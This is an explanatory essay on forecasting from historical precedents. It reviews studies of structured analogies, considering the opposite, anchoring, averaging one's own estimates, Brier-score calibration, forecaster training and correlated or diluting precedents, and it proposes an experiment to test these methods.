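In most of these experiments, people had to recall precedents from memory, and they usually recalled one or none. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests that used more precedents.

One study concerned private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and hope to sell them at a profit. Forecasts based on a reference class of past deals did better than forecasts based on a few deals the investor knew well. This is compatible with Green and Armstrong's finding that experts did better with precedents from their own experience, because Green and Armstrong compared one familiar case with one second-hand case. Knowing a case well probably helps people judge it and match its outcome correctly. A large class helps in a different way, because no single unusual deal can decide the forecast.

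The second test was the study that forecast film revenues from similar films in a database. According to Armstrong and Green, it covered 19 unreleased films, and the forecasts had less than half the error of those from regression models, which estimate a general formula for revenue from past data. Lovallo and colleagues call the method similarity-based forecasting. It resembles the weighted rules for structured analogies, but the analogies come from a database instead of an expert's memory, so forecasters always have some to use.

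This is the most impressive gain in any of the studies, and it came in the setting most favourable to the method, with many past cases, a precise record of each outcome and a single number to predict. The method was compared with statistical models, so the result shows that similar cases can be a better guide than a general formula, but not how well an experienced film executive would have done unaided.

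### The claim of a 40% reduction in error

In their 2017 guide, Armstrong and Green state that structured analogies reduced error by about 40% on average across ten tests from three studies. Those studies covered the eight conflicts, the film forecasts and the two government programmes. Litsiou and colleagues later repeated the figure as background to their own experiment.

For the conflicts, the guide gives an improvement of 41%. Green and Armstrong's original paper gives a different number for the same experiment. Unaided experts were wrong 68% of the time and experts using analogies 54%, so the reduction in error is:

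(68 − 54) ÷ 68 = 21%

The likeliest source of the 41% is the small group that was right 60% of the time and therefore wrong 40% of the time:

(68 − 40) ÷ 68 = 41%

If so, the guide compares the 23 most successful forecasts with everyone who worked unaided. This matters a great deal for the average, because the conflicts seem to make up eight of the ten tests. With 41% for each conflict and 8% for the government programmes, the films would need a reduction of about 64% to bring the average to 40%, which is consistent with errors "less than half" as large. Replacing the 41% with 21% gives:

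(8 × 21 + 64 + 8) ÷ 10 = 24%

The films arguably don't belong in the average, because the benchmark there was regression rather than unaided judgement. Leaving them out lowers the average to about 20%. The 8% for the government programmes is also fragile, because it disappears without the question about weeks. Adding the space mission would lower the average further, because the share of wrong answers there fell by only 6%, and possibly not at all among students who attended both sessions.

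Any judgment of the method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the 21% figure from the eight conflicts. It is also the fairer figure for deciding whether to use the method, because an administrator can't know in advance which experts will recall two precedents from their own lives.

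## Arguing against the favoured precedent

The experts who recalled earlier programmes before forecasting the laptop subsidy were just as overconfident as those who did not. Their instructions did not require them to look for reasons why a forecast might be wrong. People told to consider the opposite have to look for such reasons, because they must suppose that their judgement is mistaken and explain why.

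### Why asking for fairness isn't enough

People often judge a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well the evidence fits. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes this account, which comes from the psychologist Derek Koehler. While assuming the claim is true, people mostly notice evidence that agrees with it, and they then judge how likely it is from whatever has come to mind. A forecaster who asks whether a new virus will behave like SARS thinks of quarantines and contact tracing. The same forecaster may know that influenza spreads in a way that defeats those measures, but doesn't think of influenza when asking about SARS.

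If this is right, trying harder to be fair won't help much, because people can't weigh evidence they haven't thought of. They need a question that brings it to mind.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments. One concerned how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept research that supports their views and find fault with research that doesn't. The other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality, which they tend to do by looking for confirmation. They told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. According to Hirt and Markman's summary, the appeal did not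 reduce bias at all.

Lord and colleagues measured how much people's existing beliefs biased their handling of evidence. They did not measure accuracy or calibration. Someone can treat both sides of an argument evenly and still reach the wrong conclusion, or be too confident in the right one.

Motivation may matter more than this result suggests. Hirt and Markman also describe a 1995 study by Schuette and Fazio, in which people expected to have their judgements compared with an expert panel's and to justify them to other participants. These people showed no bias in how they assessed the evidence. An organisation could therefore give forecasters a specific question to answer and also tell them in advance that they will have to defend their choice of precedent.

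### Reasons against one's own answer

The best early evidence on calibration comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). The researchers gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. They answered the first ten questions this way. For the next ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer before choosing, which took about three minutes a question.

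The results for the 68 people who used the scale properly were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Picking answers at random and always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the ordinary answers were barely better. Listing reasons clearly improved the score, even without feedback on which answers were right.

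Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, 4.0 from more correct answers and 2.3 from lower confidence. Only the fall in confidence was statistically reliable, so the exercise may not have made people more accurate. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers that people had rated at 90% or more. This is a concern for anyone hoping to correct a forecast based on a favourite precedent, because people tend to be very confident in such forecasts.

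In a second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, Koriat and colleagues tested which kinds of reasons reduced overconfidence. People chose an answer, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Overconfidence fell from 9.8 to 9.4 points in the group that wrote a supporting reason, from 7.4 to 5.2 in the group that wrote a reason against, and from 6.7 to 5.7 in the group that wrote both. Calibration improved significantly only in the group that wrote just a reason against.

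There is only weak evidence that writing supporting reasons as well cancels the benefit of writing reasons against. The study's calibration score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote a reason against and in the group that wrote both kinds. The second fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each of the two answers before choosing, and they did not improve.

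Giving one reason for and one against might help less because, when people did this, the reason against often only qualified the reason for. A person might write that they remember the Sabines from a Roman legend, then add that the memory is vague. This casts some doubt on the first reason but adds no new evidence. The same could happen with Neustadt and May's two columns if someone fills the column of differences with small reservations about the likenesses.

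People can also find it hard to argue against their own answer. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. Whoever runs the exercise with forecasters should read the answers, because some people will defend the precedent without noticing.

Trivia questions are very different from forecasting, because the answers already exist and people choose between only two. Hirt and Markman cite a 1985 study by Stephen Hoch, which is closer to forecasting, as evidence that considering the opposite also reduces overconfidence when people predict events in their own lives.

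### Mechanics and a second-hand car

A precedent often supplies a number, such as a death toll or a sales figure, and the forecaster's estimate may stay close to it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Chapman and Johnson (1999) introduce it with an exercise in which people add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, decide whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, and then guess the actual year, which was 451. The year they calculated strongly influences their guesses, even though a phone number has nothing to do with Attila.

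Anchoring persists even when people are offered prizes for accuracy or warned which way the anchor will bias them. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether considering the opposite would help, with 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel to each expert's workplace and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or in other cases 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half the experts then had to give arguments against his price. Finally, all of them estimated the car's value.

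Without counterarguments, experts who had heard the high price valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who had heard the low price valued it at 2,520. With counterarguments, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. The gap shrank by two thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347.

This result is also about bias, and it is much less clear that the estimates became more accurate. Before the experiment, an independent expert had said that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Among the experts who heard the high price, the average estimate was inside that range without counterarguments and below it with them. Among those who heard the low price, counterarguments moved the average closer to the range, but it stayed below. The experts didn't state their confidence, so their calibration can't be assessed.

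The experimenter asked for counterarguments by saying that a friend thought the price was too high, or too low, so some experts may have given weight to the friend's opinion as well as to their own counterarguments. Mussweiler and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and the chance that the opposition would nominate Oskar Lafontaine. Before each estimate, students compared the chance with 20% or 80%, figures they were told had been picked at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

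Students who saw 80% and then gave three arguments against the event ended up with lower estimates, on average, than students who saw 20% and then gave three arguments for it, so the arguments more than cancelled the anchor. With only about ten students in each group, this could be chance, but people can overcorrect. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgement if people try to correct for an influence that wasn't there. A forecaster who has found a good precedent could talk themselves into rejecting it.

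### A rival in place of the opposite

Considering the opposite is simple when a question has two answers, but a precedent has no opposite. A forecaster who is thinking of SARS can only consider other epidemics, which differ from it in many ways. Hirt and Markman's experiments are useful here because they tested whether considering any plausible alternative works as well as considering the opposite.

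All three experiments began by producing a bias. When people explain why something might happen, they come to think it more likely, even if they know the event is hypothetical. In the first experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and how willing each was to take risks. In these cases, risk-taking was unrelated to success. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32.

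Other students explained two possibilities, one after the other. Their average estimates were between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. Explaining why there might be no relationship corrected the bias just as well as explaining the opposite relationship.

The second explanation returned students to the view they would have held without explaining anything, but that view was wrong. The correlation in the records they had read was zero, and students who had explained only the negative relationship came closer to it than students who had also explained another. The second explanation also didn't make students less confident in their estimates, as confidence was about the same in every group.

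The third experiment used a real forecast. In May and June 1993, 115 people who followed baseball read about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Most of them began by explaining how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would finish first.

| Teams explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
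|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of the person's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Cardinals and the Cubs were reasonable contenders, but the Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last. Explaining how the Marlins might win hardly lowered the estimate for the Expos. People's confidence in their predictions about the Expos was also lower among those who had explained a plausible rival, and almost unchanged among those who had explained the Marlins.

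Explaining a second team changed how people ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, a team most of them had not explained. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who had explained only the Expos still ranked the Phillies third on average, while those who had also explained the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked them second. The second group did not rank the Cardinals or the Cubs significantly higher than other people did. Thinking about one rival seems to have made them reconsider the whole division and notice a stronger rival.

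One season can't show whether people were well calibrated, but even the lower estimates appear to have been too high. People who explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they gave each team a 46% chance, only 8% was left for the other five teams combined. Removing the bias caused by explaining did not remove the rest of the overconfidence.

These results suggest that someone with a favoured precedent should compare it with a rival that a sensible colleague might defend. For someone who favoured SARS in early 2020, the Asian flu of the 1950s would have been a fair rival. The Black Death would have been a weak one, like the Marlins, and comparing SARS only with the Black Death might have made them surer that SARS was the right precedent.

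The experiments don't fully match a forecaster's situation. Hirt and Markman gave people information about every team, including the Phillies, while a forecaster has to recall or search for other precedents. People also explained a different outcome, whereas a rival precedent may have ended the same way as the favoured one. In the second experiment, with 548 students, even explaining a narrower or wider victory by the same football team reduced the bias, so a rival with a similar ending might still help. But that surprising result comes from a single study, and a rival that ended differently is the safer choice.

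The biggest difference is that the people in these experiments had acquired their bias a few minutes earlier, because an experimenter asked them to explain something. The leaders Khong studied had believed in their precedents for years and kept them after hearing good objections. One paragraph about a rival case will probably reduce bias less in people like these leaders.

### Averaging two estimates of one's own

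Considering the opposite can also produce a second forecast to combine with the first. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed this in 2009 and called it *dialectical bootstrapping*. People make an estimate, assume that it is wrong, think of reasons why, use those reasons to decide whether it is too high or too low, and make a new estimate. The final answer is the average of the two. When Herzog and Hertwig asked people to date historical events, averaging improved accuracy more after this exercise than when people simply guessed again.

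Suppose a bus company's manager expects a strike to last 10 days because the last one did. The manager then assumes this estimate is wrong, notices that the union has a larger strike fund this time, and makes a second estimate of 20 days. The average is 15. As with a group's forecasts, averaging helps most when the truth lies between the estimates, which the manager can't know in advance. If the strike lasts only 7 days, the first estimate was closer than the average.

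Over many forecasts, the benefit depends on how similar the errors are. If the two estimates are equally accurate overall:

average squared error after averaging = average squared error of one estimate × (1 + r) ÷ 2

Here r is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. When people simply guess again, they mostly repeat their first mistake. If r is 0.9, averaging the two estimates reduces the squared error by only 5%. If thinking about a different precedent lowers r to 0.5, the reduction is 25%. At that correlation, averaging helps even when the second estimate is worse than the first, as long as its typical error is no more than about 30% larger.

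This method is meant to improve accuracy and does little for calibration. Two estimates of 10 and 20 days at least show the manager that the length is uncertain, but "10 to 20 days" is not a 90% prediction interval. Averaging is also a poor fit for precedents that point to different kinds of outcome. If one suggests an epidemic of 8,000 cases and another suggests many millions, it is better to give each possibility its own probability.

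### When more counterarguments make people surer

Asking for ten counterarguments can help less than asking for one. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) describes an experiment that Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker published in 2002. People read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then had to think of either two or ten ways it could have ended differently.

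The experiment measured *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Thinking of two ways the war could have gone differently reduced this bias, but trying to think of ten increased it. People who had to think of two did so easily, so they concluded that another outcome had been possible. Those who had to think of ten struggled, and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

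When a forecaster struggles to list ten ways in which a precedent could mislead, the difficulty mostly reflects the number requested, because ten are hard to find for almost any event. It doesn't show that the precedent is sound. A forecaster who gets stuck after four objections to using SARS may feel that the precedent has passed a severe test, but four good objections could be more than enough to reject it.

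Asking for more than one reason can still help. When Koriat and colleagues asked for every reason people could find, calibration improved more than it did with a single reason against. But people in that experiment could stop when they ran out, and they gave only about three reasons per question, counting both sides. The danger comes from setting a target that people can't reach comfortably.

It's better to ask each person for one or two strong objections and let them add more only if they come easily. A team that wants a longer list can combine objections from several people. Five forecasters who each write down two may produce up to ten without anyone having to struggle. If someone can't think of any, asking a colleague is better than treating the lack of objections as evidence for the precedent.

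Arguing against a favoured precedent may help some people less than others. Hirt and colleagues had basketball followers explain why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Some then named plausible winners of an unrelated contest, such as an award for the best television comedy. When this task was easy, it reduced the bias towards Portland, but only among people with a low need for structure, who are fairly comfortable with ambiguity and unpredictability. People who like firm answers did not benefit, and they may also be the most attached to a single precedent.

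### What to ask about a precedent

For a forecast based on an analogy, the instruction could read: "Suppose this comparison turned out to be misleading. Which difference between the cases was responsible, and from which other case could we have foreseen the problem?"

The first sentence presents the failure as a fact. People who assume that something is true look for evidence that fits, so here they look for evidence against the precedent. The question about a difference asks for a cause, which makes it harder to answer with a small reservation than a request for "any concerns". Asking for another case gives the forecaster a rival to think about, as the Cardinals did for people who had been thinking about the Expos. Each question asks for only one answer, so few people should find the task discouraging.

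In February 2020, a forecaster relying on SARS might have argued against that precedent by noting that the new virus might spread before people felt ill, as influenza can. The forecaster could then have estimated the chance of containment with and without such early spread, instead of giving one figure that assumed the virus would behave like SARS.

The same questions can also make a forecast less alarming, as they might have for the officials who thought of 1918 after the Fort Dix outbreak.

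Forecasters should write down their probability before they answer the questions and again afterwards. Otherwise they can't tell whether the exercise changed anything, and they may remember their first view as more cautious than it was. The second figure isn't necessarily better, because explaining how a precedent could fail may make failure seem too likely, just as explaining a victory by the Expos made a victory seem too likely. A base rate, if one exists, is a useful check on both figures.

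Someone with no stake in the precedent may find objections more easily than the person who proposed it. *Known Unknowns* (2015) mentions the devil's advocate, a team member assigned to argue for the alternative, as another way to reduce overconfidence. The advocate needs a case that colleagues find plausible, for the same reason that the Cardinals example worked and the Marlins example didn't. Colleagues may also discount the objections if they know the advocate is only playing a part, so it is better to choose someone who really prefers another precedent.

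Practice may help people do this without a prompt. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training improved people's decisions in a business case outside the laboratory, apparently by reducing one-sided testing of their first hypothesis. The training used games that combined warnings about bias with personal feedback and repeated practice, so the result doesn't show what a single written instruction would achieve. A forecasting team that can't arrange such training can still put the two questions on the forecast form, just above the space for the final probability.

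## Checking whether confidence now matches accuracy

A forecasting team that writes down a probability before and after arguing against its favoured precedent may find that the second figure is usually lower. Lower confidence only helps if the team was overconfident before, which it can check by comparing both sets of figures with what happened.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

As a formula, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is:

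(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, the outcome is 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is q, the average score for saying p is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the average score worse.

The score can improve because the forecaster is better calibrated, or because the forecaster is better at telling which events will happen. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, separate the two:

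Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

To calculate these, they group forecasts with about the same probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, so zero is perfect. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It is high when events the forecaster called likely happen much more often than those called unlikely. *Variability* is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share, which no forecaster can change.

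Suppose someone forecasts whether each of 100 strikes will end within a week, giving 50 of them a 90% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance. Half of the 100 strikes end within a week. The table shows three things that might happen after this person adopts a new procedure.

| | Probabilities given | Shares that came true | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
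| Confidence falls to match accuracy | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Every forecast becomes 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Forecasts and confidence both improve | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The last row has the best Brier score, although the forecaster is still 20 points overconfident. Saying 50% every time gets rid of the overconfidence, but then no one can use the forecasts to tell which strikes will be short. To find out whether a procedure corrected overconfidence, a team has to look at calibration separately from the Brier score, and then check that resolution hasn't fallen.

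For quantities, the simplest check is the share of 90% intervals that contain the true value. In the study of two government programmes, fewer than 40% did, so the overconfidence was obvious. Smaller gaps are harder to detect, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives 20 intervals has about a 13% chance of capturing the true value in 16 or fewer of them.

One standard score for 90% intervals also penalises very wide ranges. It adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance between the range and the outcome, if the outcome falls outside it. If a strike lasts 30 days, a range of 5 to 15 days scores 10 + 20 × 15, or 310. A range of 5 to 35 scores 30, and a range of 0 to 300 scores 300, almost as bad as the range of 5 to 15.

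### When lower confidence gives a worse score

Suppose a health ministry puts the chance that quarantine will contain an outbreak at 90% because it contained a similar one. An official then adds four more precedents, two of which were contained and two of which spread widely. Three of the five outbreaks were contained, so the ministry lowers its estimate to 60%. Quarantine then contains the new outbreak. The first forecast's squared error would have been (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, while the revised forecast's is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16.

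The extra precedents made this score worse, but they may still have been worth adding. If the ministry faced many such outbreaks and contained 60% of them, always forecasting 90% would score 0.33 on average and always forecasting 60% would score 0.24. If it contained 90% of them, the averages would be 0.09 and 0.18. The 60% forecast is better whenever the true rate is below 75%, halfway between the two forecasts, and we can't tell from one outbreak whether the rate is above or below that.

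A question from September 2011 shows how a sensible forecast can score badly. It asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. According to Mellers and colleagues, their best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams trained to use base rates scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. (These scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles the Brier score for yes-or-no questions.)

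A team needs a lot of forecasts to judge a procedure. If someone's predictions come true 70% of the time in the long run, the share that come true in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about ten percentage points, which could hide the overconfidence the team is looking for. With 400 independent predictions, the typical error is about two points.

### Training people to use comparison classes

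The clash question came from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to a training course that took less than an hour. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, write that the course told people to consider several reference classes before the details of the event. One exercise asked whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia the following March. The course put the share of long-lived autocracies that survive another year at about 90%. People were to start from that figure and then adjust for the king's illness by considering how such regimes fare when a ruler dies.

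The course made forecasts more accurate. Among people who worked alone in the first year, it lowered the average score, again on the scale from 0 to 2, from 0.44 to 0.40 for forecasts made in a question's first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 for those made in its last week. Over the four years of the tournament, trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 12% better each year. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years, though the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution.

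In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) looked at confidence in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They counted a forecast as correct if the person had given the highest probability to the outcome that happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
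| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

For people working alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points, and their share of correct forecasts rose by 0.8 points. Overconfidence fell almost as much in teams, but that change was not statistically reliable.

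Training had little overconfidence to remove, though. The untrained forecasters here were 4 points overconfident, compared with 9 points for the volunteers in Koriat and colleagues' trivia experiment under ordinary instructions. One likely reason is that the tournament's website made everyone give a probability to every possible outcome, so even untrained people had to consider alternatives. Everyone also saw their scores regularly.

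Training also didn't fix overconfidence in the most confident forecasts. People said they were completely certain in 7.8% of cases, but they were right in only 84% of those. Accuracy fell off at the top of the confidence scale in all four groups. Someone with a favourite precedent may well be making this kind of overconfident forecast.

The course's results don't show how much of the improvement came from thinking about past cases, because the course also taught people to average several opinions and use statistical models, warned them directly about overconfidence, and gave them a practice test with feedback on their confidence. The warning alone might have lowered their confidence.

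In the first year, some volunteers instead took a course on imagining alternative futures and questioning assumptions. Mellers and colleagues found that it also improved accuracy, though less than the course on reference classes did. Among people who answered more than 30 questions, the two courses worked about equally well. Considering alternatives may therefore help even without a list of past cases.

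In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes" made more accurate forecasts than those who ticked nothing. But they ticked it for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, perhaps mainly when a good class was easy to find. Careful people may also have been more likely to look for one. Even if the classes did help, a base rate from many cases is different from one rival precedent, which can show that another outcome is possible but not how common it is.

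There is less evidence that practice comparing a few cases makes people better calibrated. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 154 students to three groups. One group learned about ten biases, including overconfidence, by comparing examples. Another heard about the biases without comparing examples, and the third had no training. Four weeks later, the students who had compared examples had improved only on tasks about statistical principles.

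### Rival explanations in a matrix

Intelligence agencies teach a method for weighing rival explanations, called *analysis of competing hypotheses*. Analysts put the explanations in the columns of a matrix and the evidence in the rows. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2, then add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. A forecaster could adapt this to precedents by labelling one column "this virus will behave like SARS" and another "this virus will behave like the Asian flu".

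The scoring rule can favor an explanation with less support. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support the first.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half learned it in a half-day session and then used it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% or 45%) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. The correct answer was the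 Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

Nine of the 25 analysts who used the matrix chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave a scorable answer. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Only three analysts with the matrix took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 without it. Even someone who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly would have put the smallest tribe, the Acanda, slightly ahead of the Conda, at 36% to 33%, if they ignored the sizes.

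The matrix did help analysts think about which evidence was useful. Twenty of those who used it considered how well each characteristic distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the others. But just five followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment mostly tested what people do after a short course rather than the method as its designers intended. Participants in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also failed to apply the method properly, and neither group showed the bias it was meant to correct.

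The analysts in the tribe experiment also gave probabilities, which Mandel and colleagues compared with the correct ones. Analysts without the matrix were slightly more accurate. Accuracy improved far more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for example by making those for the four tribes add up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, these two steps reduced the average error by 61%.

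The task gave everyone all four possibilities, and every analyst without the matrix identified them all, so the experiment only compared two ways of weighing known rivals. The results therefore don't show that considering a rival precedent is useless. They do suggest that anyone who puts precedents in a matrix should add a row for how often each kind of outcome happens.

### Five precedents that count as one

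Several precedents that agree can make a forecaster too confident. In early 2020, someone defending the comparison between the new coronavirus and SARS could have pointed out that Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan, Toronto and Hanoi had all contained SARS in 2003. Five successes look like much stronger evidence than one, but all five places faced the same virus, which spread mainly after people developed symptoms. If the new virus spread earlier, all five precedents would mislead in the same way.

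A standard formula shows how much such a list is worth. If the outcomes of any two precedents have a correlation of r, then the average of n precedents is as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five uncorrelated precedents count as 5 independent ones. If the correlation r is 0.5, they count as about 1.7, and if r is 0.8, as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more cases of the same kind barely helps, since even 100 precedents with a correlation of 0.8 count as fewer than 1.3 independent ones.

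Ignoring the correlation can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of containment, and each independent success doubles the odds. After five successes, the odds are 32 to 1, or 97%. If the five successes amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. If containment then fails, the 97% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 and the 67% forecast gets 0.44.

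Precedents can also be dependent because the same person chose them. Suppose an official who believes in quarantine searches the records until he finds five successes. If he would have found five whether or not quarantine usually works, the list is no evidence of how often it works. This is true even if each case is accurate and has its own cause, because he chose all five for being successes.

Extra information often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Moore and colleagues cite a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists who learned more about patients' lives became more confident in their diagnoses, but not correspondingly more accurate. Reading about a fifth city that contained SARS could easily have the same effect on a forecaster.

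It is less clear whether people overlook correlation when they use past cases. Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2018), in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, describe earlier investment experiments in which people ignored it. In one, by Eyster and Weizsäcker, people had information about how investments moved together but still tended to divide their money equally between them. Radoc and colleagues suspected that reasoning from past cases might cause this, because someone who adds up past results, weighted by similarity, considers each result separately.

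In their own experiment, Radoc and colleagues showed people past results from two lotteries and then asked how much one of them was worth. Some knew that the lotteries were independent, some that they tended to pay out together, and some that one tended to pay out when the other didn't. The researchers found no evidence that people neglected the correlation. The only puzzle was that the last group judged the chances of winning sensibly, but their valuations didn't match correct reasoning from the same evidence.

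People can evidently take correlation into account when somebody tells them about it. Historical precedents don't come labeled with their correlations, so forecasters have to look for them. They can ask whether changing a single fact would have changed the outcomes of both precedents in a pair. If so, they can treat the two as one case. For the five places that contained SARS, that fact is when patients became infectious.

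### Weak precedents that dilute a strong one

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and let weak precedents outweigh a good one. Suppose a bus company has one excellent precedent, a dispute last year with the same union over the same issue, which ended in a settlement. From this alone, a well-calibrated manager would put the chance of another settlement at 80%. A colleague then adds four disputes from other industries that all ended in strikes. The manager rates the good precedent 9 for similarity and each of the others 3. The similarity-weighted chance of a settlement is now 9 ÷ 21, or 43%.

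If the four disputes are irrelevant to bus drivers, the forecast should stay at 80%. Giving each dispute a low weight isn't enough, because several low weights can together exceed one high weight. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 43% scores about 0.30. Psychologists call it a *dilution effect* when irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information.

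Dilution is easy to mistake for good judgement, because a manager who moves from 80% to 43% seems more open-minded. Scoring many forecasts would reveal the problem, since settlements the manager gave a 43% chance would happen about 80% of the time. Mandel and colleagues mention a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were already underconfident, and making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. A procedure that lowered those analysts' confidence further would have worsened their calibration.

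To avoid dilution, a forecaster can imagine that a precedent had ended the other way. If the forecast wouldn't change, the precedent doesn't belong in the calculation. The manager might find, for example, that the forecast would be the same if an airport dispute had ended in a settlement instead of a strike. A dispute that would have changed the forecast should stay on the list, even if its actual outcome is unwelcome.

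### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies gave people different sets of precedents and then checked both the accuracy and the calibration of their forecasts. An experiment could do this with real questions whose answers will be known within a year.

For each question, the researchers would list past cases using a fixed rule, and people who don't know the cases' outcomes would rate their similarity. The researchers would pick one of the most similar cases at random as the main precedent, so that it would point to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. All the forecasters would read about this case and write down a probability. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups:

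- one precedent, with extra time to study it
- several precedents that ended the same way as the main one
- several precedents, some of which ended differently
- one precedent and an instruction to consider the opposite

Everyone would get the same amount of time and then give a final probability. For questions about quantities, they would give a best estimate and a 90% interval. Since the researchers supply the precedents, the results wouldn't depend on who can recall more cases.

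Comparing each group with the people who had only one precedent would help separate the possible effects:

| Change compared with one precedent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Confidence falls towards accuracy, and resolution stays the same | The procedure corrected overconfidence |
| Confidence falls below accuracy, and the Brier score gets worse | Weak precedents diluted a strong one |
| Confidence rises when precedents agree, but accuracy doesn't | People counted the same evidence more than once |
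| Accuracy and confidence rise equally | Forecasts improved, but overconfidence remained |

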